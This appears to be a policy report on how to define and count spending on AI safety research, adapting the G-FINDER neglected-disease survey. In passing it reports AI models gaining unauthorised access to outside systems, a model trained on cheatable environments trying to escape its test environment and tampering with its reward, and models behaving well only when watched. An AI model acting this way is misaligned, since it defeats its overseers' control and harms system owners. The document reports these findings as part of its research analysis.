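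Some estimates instead measure the economic benefit to the countries that pay for the research. TB Alliance's *New Report Finds Investing in Global Health R&D Delivers Returns* describes an Impact Global Health analysis in which rich countries' governments spent $71 billion on global health research from 2007 and gained $511 billion in economic growth at home, or about $7 per dollar. That return may persuade a finance ministry, but it doesn't measure whether patients have the products they need.

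A funder deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar, which none of these ratios measures. The average return can be high even when funders are spending too much. Suppose they have funded four projects that cost $100 million each and produced benefits of $8 billion, $1.5 billion, $400 million and $100 million. The total benefit is $10 billion on $400 million of spending, an average of $25 per dollar. But the last project only repaid its cost, and if the best unfunded project would return less, they should stop.

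The next dollar can also do more good than the average dollar. If a promising vaccine has passed phase 2 and lacks only the money for its final trial, funders have already paid for the earlier work, and the remaining cost may be small relative to the benefit. To find out whether such opportunities exist, someone would have to look at good projects that funders turned down or that stalled for lack of money. G-FINDER records the grants that funders paid, so it has no information on these projects.

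### More candidates without more money

The neglected-disease pipeline has grown by more than half since 2015, while spending has stagnated. This suggests that money is not the only thing that limits research, because if it were, the number of candidates would rise and fall with spending, perhaps after a delay.

Bandara and colleagues report that the number of candidates for an unchanged list of diseases grew from 538 in 2017 to 690 in 2019, or by 28%. With a longer list, the 2019 count was 754, so nearly a third of the apparent growth from 538 to 754 came from counting more diseases. The largest real increase was for Ebola, but G-FINDER reports Ebola funding separately from funding for neglected diseases. Comparing this pipeline with the neglected-disease total would therefore include the Ebola candidates but leave out the money that paid for them.

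Early candidates are also cheap. In the model, preclinical work on a simple vaccine costs $6.7 million and its phase 3 trial costs $201 million, including manufacturing. Funders could take 30 such vaccines through preclinical work for the price of one phase 3 trial. A growing pipeline with flat spending may therefore mean that researchers are getting more for their money, or that later trials will need large sums that nobody has agreed to provide.

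We cannot tell which it is from the number of expected launches. Bandara and colleagues' total rose from 128 to 196 on the unchanged list of diseases, but the model assumes that funders pay for every candidate that succeeds in one phase to enter the next. It predicts what the pipeline would produce with enough money, so a higher number does not show that the money is available.

### Following antibacterial money

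G-FINDER covers tuberculosis, but its market test excludes most other antibacterial research, including nearly all the work on resistant hospital infections. The Global Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR) R&D Hub, an international partnership of governments and charitable funders, tracks funding for this research. Its online dashboard lists grants from public and charitable funders by type of microbe and type of research, so users can see which areas each funder supports.

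A dashboard of grants captures little of what companies spend from their own funds, and most of the groups doing early antibacterial work are companies. Its totals are therefore a poor guide to the cost of the antibacterial pipeline that WHO reviews. Adding them to G-FINDER's totals would also risk counting tuberculosis grants twice.

### Has tracking changed funding?

Young and colleagues took their list of diseases from G-FINDER and searched its grant records for candidates. Campaigners such as TB Alliance quote G-FINDER's totals when they ask governments for more money. Bandara and colleagues list several recent attempts to coordinate research across countries, including the Global AMR R&D Hub and WHO's Global Observatory on Health R&D, which gathers data on health research.

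WHO has also used this kind of analysis to advise governments. After its expert group reported, WHO asked TDR to explore a new research fund. TDR used the Portfolio-to-Impact model to compare funds of different sizes and concluded that filling significant gaps would take at least $100 million a year, enough to support 25 to 40 projects at a time. WHO later used the model to estimate the cost of preparing products against epidemics.

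The Gates Foundation's use of the model comes closest to a spending decision. Young and colleagues report that the foundation, which had supported the model's development, used it to estimate the costs of its portfolio. But the foundation had been costing its projects since 2010, before the model existed, so it might have made the same grants without the model.

These cases show that officials and funders used the figures, but not that anyone gave more money or moved it to a different disease as a result. A costed proposal for a fund, for example, doesn't show that anyone paid into it.

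The spending trend doesn't settle the question either. Young and colleagues note that, apart from a surge in Ebola funding, funding for neglected-disease products fell steadily from 2009, soon after G-FINDER began, to 2015. That is disappointing if the survey was meant to raise the total, but funding might have fallen further without it.

Funding for individual diseases is no easier to interpret. Snakebite research, which G-FINDER added to its scope after August 2019, received record funding in 2023, according to Impact Global Health. The survey may have drawn attention to snakebite, but advisers may also add a disease because interest in it is already growing, as happened with leprosy vaccines, and that interest would attract funders with or without the survey.

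Funders' own records would provide better evidence. If a foundation's board papers showed that it had planned to cut a programme but kept the grant after seeing in G-FINDER that nobody else was funding the work, the survey would have affected the decision. The annual total would not show this, because a grant kept at the same level adds the same amount whatever the reason for keeping it.

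## Deciding which AI work counts as safety research

The builders of an AI safety tracker need a written scope before they can count a grant or a paper. G-FINDER's team could start from lists of neglected diseases that health bodies had published, but AI safety has several published definitions, which differ on whether whole fields of research count.

### The definitions in use

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which publishes statistics on AI research, has one of the most detailed definitions of AI safety research. It counts research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". If a developer hasn't said what a system is for, ETO assumes that it isn't meant to do anything a reasonable person would condemn. Research on preventing a credit-scoring system from discriminating by race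 therefore counts, because ETO assumes the system isn't meant to discriminate.

ETO counts only research that bears directly on the safety of AI systems. An article on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics are better than the alternatives probably would not. ETO also leaves out predictions that AI might eventually destabilise governments, because the effect is too indirect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, lists assessing AI's downstream impacts among its priorities.

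*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a narrower scope. It covers only three kinds of technical research. Robustness research keeps systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers what people want instead of following a fixed objective. Toner and Acharya did not claim that these three areas cover the whole field.

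A 2026 classification of papers from three large machine-learning conferences reserves the label "AI safety" for work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. It puts fairness in a separate class, and truthfulness and reliability in another.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the broadest definition, which includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. In the table, "misuse" means people deliberately using AI to do harm.

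| Topic | ETO | Toner and Acharya | 2026 conference classification | Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | Counted, except pure theory | Not searched for | Separate class | Counted |
| Privacy | Mostly not counted | Not searched for | No category of its own | Counted |
| Robustness | Counted | Counted | Attacks counted, general reliability separate | Counted |
| Interpretability | Counted | Counted | Counted, but "explainable AI" separate | Counted |
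| Misalignment | Counted | Partly, as reward learning | Counted | Counted |
| Misuse | Partly, as malicious inputs | Partly, as attacks on models | Counted | Counted |

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to cases where nobody is attacking the system. Under that definition, defences against malicious users would count as security, which would remove most of the last row.

Definitions also differ on whether to include research on products already in use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only technical research on developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also includes research on what happens after release, such as whether a chatbot's design makes it addictive. These choices help explain why published estimates of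 safety research's share range from under 1% of all AI research to about 12% of generative AI research, although the counts also cover different years and kinds of papers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition of AI safety research matters because it affects who counts as an expert and what research gets priority. They want a broad definition so that people judge each way of reducing harm on its merits. A tracker can be equally broad, but their test depends on a project's aims, which are hard to check. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warn that researchers have an incentive to describe work on general capability as safety research when they apply for grants. ETO's test is easier to apply because it depends on whether safety is the main subject of the research. A paper on an unrelated subject does not qualify just because it includes a short passage on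 social impact.

Applying any of these definitions takes judgement. Toner and Acharya sampled each group of papers to estimate what share was relevant. Their estimate for the largest group, on attacks that fool AI models, was 96%. For one group of reward-learning papers, they give 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. They found reward learning an awkward fit because much of it seemed intended to make robots more responsive to users, which a robot maker would pay for.

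### G-FINDER's filter in AI terms

G-FINDER's tests of burden, need and market translate into three questions about a type of AI research:

1. Does the harm fall largely on people other than the buyer?
2. Are present methods insufficient?
3. Is the commercial reason to fund the work insufficient?

Research would be in scope only if all three answers were yes. The second question excludes little unless the tracker specifies which systems safety methods must be good enough for, because almost none are adequate for systems far more capable than today's. The third depends on what counts as a commercial reason. Delaney and colleagues sort companies' incentives into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Strictly, only usefulness gives a developer a product reason, but fear of a scandal or a fine can also persuade it to pay for research.

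Here are plausible answers for six cases:

| Case | Harm mostly to others? | Methods insufficient? | Commercial reason insufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Partly | Only for work people cannot judge | No |
| Defence against jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Interpretability | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Theoretical alignment work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
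| Anthropic's move of 150 engineers | Partly | Mostly no | No |

Training on human feedback makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes AI assistants more helpful. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and 31 were about improving human feedback.

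Excluding the whole category would also remove research on supervising systems whose work people cannot check. In one such method, two copies of a model argue against each other before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues considered this method too undeveloped to help with the products of 2024. The tracker could restrict the category, as G-FINDER does with HIV drugs, to research on tasks that people cannot judge. This would still include some commercial work, because a model that learns to solve harder mathematics problems is also easier to sell.

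**Defence against jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The customer may be the attacker, so the victims are mostly other people. But developers already pay for defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity, such as writing malware. Most customers don't benefit from this directly, so developers probably do it mainly because of reputation and regulation. The filter would exclude this research because companies fund some of it, without anyone checking whether they fund enough.

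Anthropic is using interpretability methods to investigate why its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. This work is valuable to the company, although it isn't a product feature. The law can also create demand for interpretability research. Toner and Acharya suggest that such research may have accelerated in Europe because a 2016 privacy law seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Whether the commercial reason is sufficient probably varies by project.

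Tests for deceptive behaviour check whether a model hides what it is doing, for example by behaving well only when it detects signs that it is being watched. A bad result may delay a launch, so developers have little commercial reason to look for one. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. They did not expect companies to have much more reason to fund such work in future.

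Two years later, after its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic did some of this research. It trained a model on 80 faulty training environments in which cheating earned a high score. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. The embarrassing incident evidently gave Anthropic a reason to do the research, but one experiment doesn't prove that companies will fund enough of it.

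**Theoretical alignment work.** Mathematical and philosophical research on how future systems might come to pursue harmful goals most clearly passes all three tests, because it produces nothing to sell. It is also the easiest to miss. ETO excludes research agendas and tends to exclude papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. Arb Research acknowledges that its catalogue of AI safety work mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". A tracker with the same weakness would undercount theoretical work, the research it most needs to cover.

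In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met their targets and could return to their old work. Among other changes, the effort reduced the number of accounts with access to customer data and set up computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

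Preventing criminals from stealing a dangerous model benefits outsiders, but it also protects Anthropic's property and customers. Most of this security work was probably engineering with known methods, not research. If all 150 people had spent three months on it, that would equal 37.5 full-time equivalents for the year. A tracker that counted them as safety researchers would show a sharp rise in spring and a sharp fall in summer. It should record such work separately, as safety operations.

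### Why commercial reward should be a tag

Using these questions to decide what counts would make the tracker's total unreliable. Motives are mixed, as Anthropic's willingness to postpone product features for security shows, and people can disagree about which motive was sufficient. Commercial rewards also change, which is why G-FINDER dropped dengue vaccines. A tracker with this filter would likewise have counted training on human feedback while it was an experimental safety technique and dropped it once it improved products.

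It would be better to count all safety research and tag each item for commercial usefulness. In a made-up example, funders spend 60 on methods already in products and 40 on interpretability in each of two years. In the second year, a developer releases a product that uses the interpretability research.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total with a filter on commercial reward | 40 | 0 |
| Total for all safety research | 100 | 100 |
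| Part tagged as used in a product | 60 | 100 |

Tagging research that a product has adopted keeps the total stable and lets users see the adoption, whereas filtering it out makes the field appear to disappear.

Tags should depend on signs that outsiders can check:

- a developer's documentation says that a released product uses the method
- a company sells the method or advertises it to customers
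- a law requires it

These signs need separate tags because they can conflict. For example, classifiers that block malware are part of a released product, but few customers would pay extra for them. Each tag needs a date, and the tracker should keep old tags when it adds new ones. Users could then choose either the latest tags or those that applied when the money was spent.

A company's use of research in a product doesn't show that it would have funded the research for that reason alone. We can infer even less from a missing tag. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research secret if it also makes their systems more capable, because publishing it would help competitors. The most profitable work may therefore be the hardest to identify, so the tracker needs an "unknown" value as well as yes and no.

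### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues tried to separate safety from general capability by measurement rather than argument. Researchers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If scores on a safety benchmark rise only because models become more capable, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the better score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

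The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's result on it became its capability score.

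Next, they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones.

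Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40% low. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark at that level is hardly distinct from them. These are some of the results, with scores arranged so that higher always means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
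| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked models' general capability. The results often depended on the choice of measure. For example, a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which isolates the error in the model's confidence, had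 a correlation of only 20.1%.

A property with a high correlation can still be important for safety, but it tends to improve as developers build more capable models, so Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers work on problems that will persist. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

The models in the test, such as Llama 3 70B, are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a related test on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They used four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on the safe records alone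 correlated at only 0.16.

That second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, so a small sample can lead to almost the opposite conclusion. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is also small. A benchmark can also reward something that is neither safety nor capability. Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results scored.

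Ren and colleagues recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capability. A tracker could record this correlation where it exists, but many research projects have no benchmark. The 2024 test left out interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks, and theoretical work may never have any. The correlation also can't replace the commercial tags. Developers build defences against jailbreaks into their products, even though resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability.

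### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

Delaney and colleagues write that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. A model that understands instructions better makes fewer accidental mistakes, but it is also worth more to customers and could do more damage if a criminal used it. Calling research that improves this ability safety spending may be misleading, because it could also speed up the development of the systems that people worry about.

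Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined but think researchers can still identify safety goals that are distinct from general capability. Some later evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). They also found that models' scores on two tests of whether a model goes along with harmful requests had a correlation of 0.72, even after adjusting for general knowledge. The uncertainty is large because this comparison covered only 19 models, but willingness to help with harm seems to be more than a by-product of how much a model knows.

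Defining safety research as whatever does not correlate with capability would still be a mistake for a tracker. Those correlations change with new models and training methods, so the tracker's scope would keep changing, as it would with a filter on commercial reward. The definition would also exclude reliability research that prevents accidents.

A tracker needs rules that different people apply in much the same way, even if the boundary is imperfect. Judging by Toner and Acharya's figures, such agreement is realistic for attacks on models and much harder for reward learning. Where people disagree, the tracker can publish its total with and without the disputed research. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 company papers, for example, and leaving out those on human feedback would reduce the total to 49.

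## Counting the money spent on AI safety

Most published figures on AI safety spending come from philanthropic funders, which release grant lists and plans. Governments publish a few budget lines, and developers publish almost nothing about their own spending, so a total of the available figures would mostly measure philanthropic spending.

### Philanthropy

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiles figures for 13 funders, including Manifund, which runs a website where people propose projects to donors. The amounts in the bulletin's table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but 89% of the 2026 total comes from plans or estimates for five funders.

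Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Gates Foundation provides an even larger share of philanthropic money for neglected disease research, but governments pay for most of the research in that field. Nobody knows what share of AI safety research governments and developers pay for.

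Four figures for Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2025 range from $157 million to $409 million, depending on what counts. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the narrowest figure, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the next narrowest. Manifund took the other two from the funder's online grant lists.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 |
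|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million |
| Listed grants from its main AI fund | – | $324 million |
| The same, plus a fund for catastrophic risks in general | – | $409 million |

Technical safety funding more than tripled in a year, while the broader category roughly doubled. G-FINDER would mostly leave out field-building, such as training programmes and events. A tracker that closely followed G-FINDER's rules would start from the $157 million, not the $409 million in Manifund's table.

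The online lists are also incomplete. They omit a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving calls its largest AI safety grant ever, made to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The 2025 total for the general fund also dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants.

Publishing grants late can create a false trend in funding data. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, added up grants from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that supports AI safety along with global health and animal welfare. Annual funding seemed to have fallen steadily since 2022. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After adding unpublished grants and more funders, Jacco withdrew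 the conclusion that funding had steadily fallen. The new totals were more complete for 2024 and 2025 but no longer comparable with earlier years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, about 86% of it for AI. Counting only organisations that clearly work on AI gives $28 million, and including all the money for organisations that do some AI work gives nearly $31 million. Manifund's table includes the full $34.3 million, so it overstates AI funding by about $5 million.

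Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, according to one of its staff. Longview later put its total for all causes at more than $75 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, gave $15 million.

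Plans for the coming year are less reliable than any of these figures. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, almost three times as much as in 2025. It committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025.

Older estimates of spending on AI safety are of historical interest only. They put the whole field's spending at about $9 million in 2017 and spending by effective altruists alone at about $40 million in 2019. These estimates cover different groups of funders, so they don't form a consistent series with the 2025 figures, although the field has clearly grown a great deal.

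### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced AI models, advises officials, carries out research and gives grants. DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. The department warns that these figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

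If the budget stays at £60 million and prices rise by 2% a year, it will buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. The budget pays for testing and advice as well as research, so a tracker would need a breakdown before counting all of it.

Canada gave $27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, to run an AI safety programme. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded $2.4 million of this to 12 projects in 2025. The amounts are probably in Canadian dollars. The article describes the $2.4 million in different places as awarded, deployed and invested, so it is unclear how much the researchers had received by the end of the year. Some of the projects are about disinformation or companion chatbots, which a tracker with a narrow scope would leave out.

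US spending is harder to total because several agencies fund relevant research under different programmes. One of these, AI Forge, is run jointly by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military research agency. According to Manifund, it offers universities about $1.5 million per award for one-year projects on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Without the number of awards, nobody can work out the programme's total cost. A tracker would have to search the agencies' grant databases, as G-FINDER does for the US National Institutes of Health.

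A government programme may include philanthropic money. The National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Recording the full $20 million as government spending and the $5 million as philanthropy would count the $5 million twice and give a total of $25 million.

### What developers do not disclose

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish safety research, but none of them publishes how much it spends on that research each year, or enough information about staff and compute (the use of computer chips to train, test or run AI models) for outsiders to calculate it. This unreported spending could easily be larger than all the philanthropic spending, or much smaller.

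Outsiders have tried to fill this gap by guessing the number of safety staff, multiplying by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. One such estimate, from a few years ago, put the combined spending of four companies at about $32 million a year. It used a range of 5 to 20 safety researchers for OpenAI, so the staff count alone was uncertain by a factor of four.

Doubling salaries is also a poor way to allow for other costs. According to tax returns, total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work, but 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs experiments on AI models. A company with thousands of its own chips might have an even higher ratio. The estimate is therefore too rough to include in a tracker's total.

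Developers disclose more about the money they give to outside researchers than about their internal spending. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who together received more than $5 million. These grants do not indicate how much developers spend on their own safety research.

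The main figures describe money at different stages:

| Funder | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | 2025 | $157 million | Reported as given | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, broader AI work | 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | Over $60 million | Directed, mostly through advice to donors | Manifund |
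| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34 million, 86% for AI | Recommended | Manifund (total only) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned | DSIT |
| Canada, through CIFAR | 2025 | $2.4 million | Awarded | Davidson |
| Developers' own research | 2025 | Not disclosed | – | – |

Adding up this column would be a mistake, even after converting the currencies, because the first row is probably part of the second and some of the planned or recommended money may never reach a researcher.

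### Counting the same money twice

Money for AI safety often passes through several organisations, each of which may publish a figure for it. In this made-up example, a foundation gives 10 to an intermediary, which gives 8 to a research institute and keeps the rest for its own costs:

| Published record | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foundation's list of grants | 10 |
| Intermediary's list of grants | 8 |
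| Institute's announcement of money received | 8 |
| Sum of the records | 26 |
| New money | 10 |

If the intermediary also announced the 10 it had received, the total would rise to 36. An AI safety tracker could count only the first payment, as G-FINDER does, provided each record includes the payer, the recipient and a payment reference.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small AI safety grants, closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. It put roughly $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders choose grants together, and set aside $0.9 million to start a successor fund. Manifund's table for 2026 has one row of $4 million for the old fund and its successor and another of $45 million for Lightcone Commons, so the $2 million appears in both.

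Manifund acknowledges such overlaps and doubts that they change the overall picture. That is probably right for the combined total, but the effect on a small funder's total can be large. In 2025 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund's website, about 30% of the $5.9 million that Manifund reported for the year.

Pooled funds are harder to break down by source when nobody publishes the individual contributions. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. The institute also reports more than £15 million in grant funding, some of which may already be counted in the £27 million. A tracker should record a pooled fund as a single entry until its backers report their shares, without estimating how much came from companies.

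How a tracker removes duplicates also affects its total. Suppose a charity makes a grant of 10, using 4 from a large foundation and 6 from small donors. If the tracker deletes the whole grant because the foundation contributed, it loses the 6 from small donors. If it instead deducts 4 from the foundation's total, the overall amount is correct. Jacco used the second method and thought an earlier compilation had removed too much by using the first.

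Some investments could appear in the totals for two unrelated causes. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI safety company, it now normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The foundation will record a donation of shares, while an AI tracker might record the original investment. Both records can be correct, but adding them would count the money twice.

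Manifund's *Trace* (2026) is a public database that would save a new tracker a lot of work. By November 2026 it listed more than 4,900 grants, worth $3.5 billion in total. Its sources include funders' grant lists, US tax filings and recipients' announcements, so the same payment can appear in several of them and someone has to match the records. Manifund acknowledges that AI systems assigned most of the cause labels and that some entries are only its best guesses for funders that do not report. A tracker could start from the itemised grants but should check the labels and exclude the guesses from its total.

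### Promises and payments

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the developers' AI Safety Fund. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists one grant to FAR.AI of $28.675 million over three years. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, nearly all of it came from Coefficient Giving, although FAR.AI describes its funders as diverse.

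The grant looks very different as a commitment and as yearly payments. The payment schedule is not public, so the second row assumes three equal payments starting in 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | $28.7 million | $0 | $0 |
| Payments | $9.6 million | $9.6 million | $9.6 million |

FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The $30 million comes to about $10 million a year, or about $330,000 per researcher with a staff of 30, and it also covers events, fellowships and a policy team. Treating the total as a yearly budget would raise the figure to about $1 million per researcher.

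Larger multi-year commitments can also distort totals for the whole field. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants add more than $138 million to its commitments for 2026, but they give the two organisations only about $58 million a year to spend. Part of the growth in commitments may therefore come from longer grants, and a year with few renewals could look like a collapse in funding.

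Funders do not always pay what they promise. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have materialised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduced the total for its main 2026 round from $64.6 million to $63.1 million after announcing it. In one case it withdrew a recommendation because of a recipient's public statements.

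The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience in June 2026. By November it had not published a list of them. Across all its programmes, it had announced $815 million by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation may well pay the rest, but a tracker that counted announcements would have recorded about four times the amount paid.

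In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It made the best-known promise in the field when it pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

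The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has published no record of the team's compute use that would settle the matter. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team would get 20 units in total, or an average of five a year over four years. If the company was using 400 units a year by the end of that period, five units would be just over 1% of its annual use, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

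Anyone who recorded the promise as spending would have credited OpenAI with a fifth of its compute in 2023 and had no later figure to correct the entry. An AI safety tracker should therefore count only disbursements, as G-FINDER does. For compute, that means the chip time researchers used during the year. The tracker can list promises in a separate table, with the date and the amount delivered so far, so that readers can easily see when a promise isn't being fulfilled.

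### What companies should report

The staff-time section of G-FINDER's company form would work for AI developers with little change. The direct-costs section is hard to apply to compute, which is often a large cost, and to AI agents that do research themselves.

G-FINDER's rule against counting overheads and the cost of capital would exclude most of the cost of compute from an AI safety tracker. Developers that own their chips have already paid for them, so an experiment's only new expenses may be electricity and maintenance. The wear on the chips could easily be classed as an overhead and excluded too.

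Suppose a safety team uses one million chip-hours in a year. With made-up prices, its recorded compute spending could differ more than sevenfold:

| What the price includes | Price per chip-hour | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and maintenance | $0.40 | $0.4 million |
| The same, plus a share of the chips' purchase cost | $1.20 | $1.2 million |
| What a customer would pay to rent the chips | $3.00 | $3.0 million |

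The middle row is closest to what the research costs the company. If the company could have rented the same chips to customers, the last row better measures what it gives up. A company that wanted to look generous would choose the last row, and one that bought its compute from a cloud provider would have to use it. If each company picked its own price, comparisons between them would mean little.

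Donated compute is also hard to value. NVIDIA announced a donation of compute "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year, for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. British cloud companies will provide the compute. NVIDIA did not explain in the announcement how it calculated the value. If it used rental prices, the donation may cost NVIDIA much less than $250 million.

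CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports a donation of computing resources, though the headline could easily lead readers to think it was cash. Part of the donation will also support laboratories that develop new AI architectures and help AI systems learn, work that may fall outside a tracker's scope.

A company should therefore report chip-hours and the type of chip, and leave the pricing to the tracker. The tracker could apply the same published price to every company and show the result at both internal cost and rental price. It would also have to adjust for better chips. If a new chip does three times as much work per hour, a team can do the same research in a third of the chip-hours, and someone who looked only at hours would think the team had cut back.

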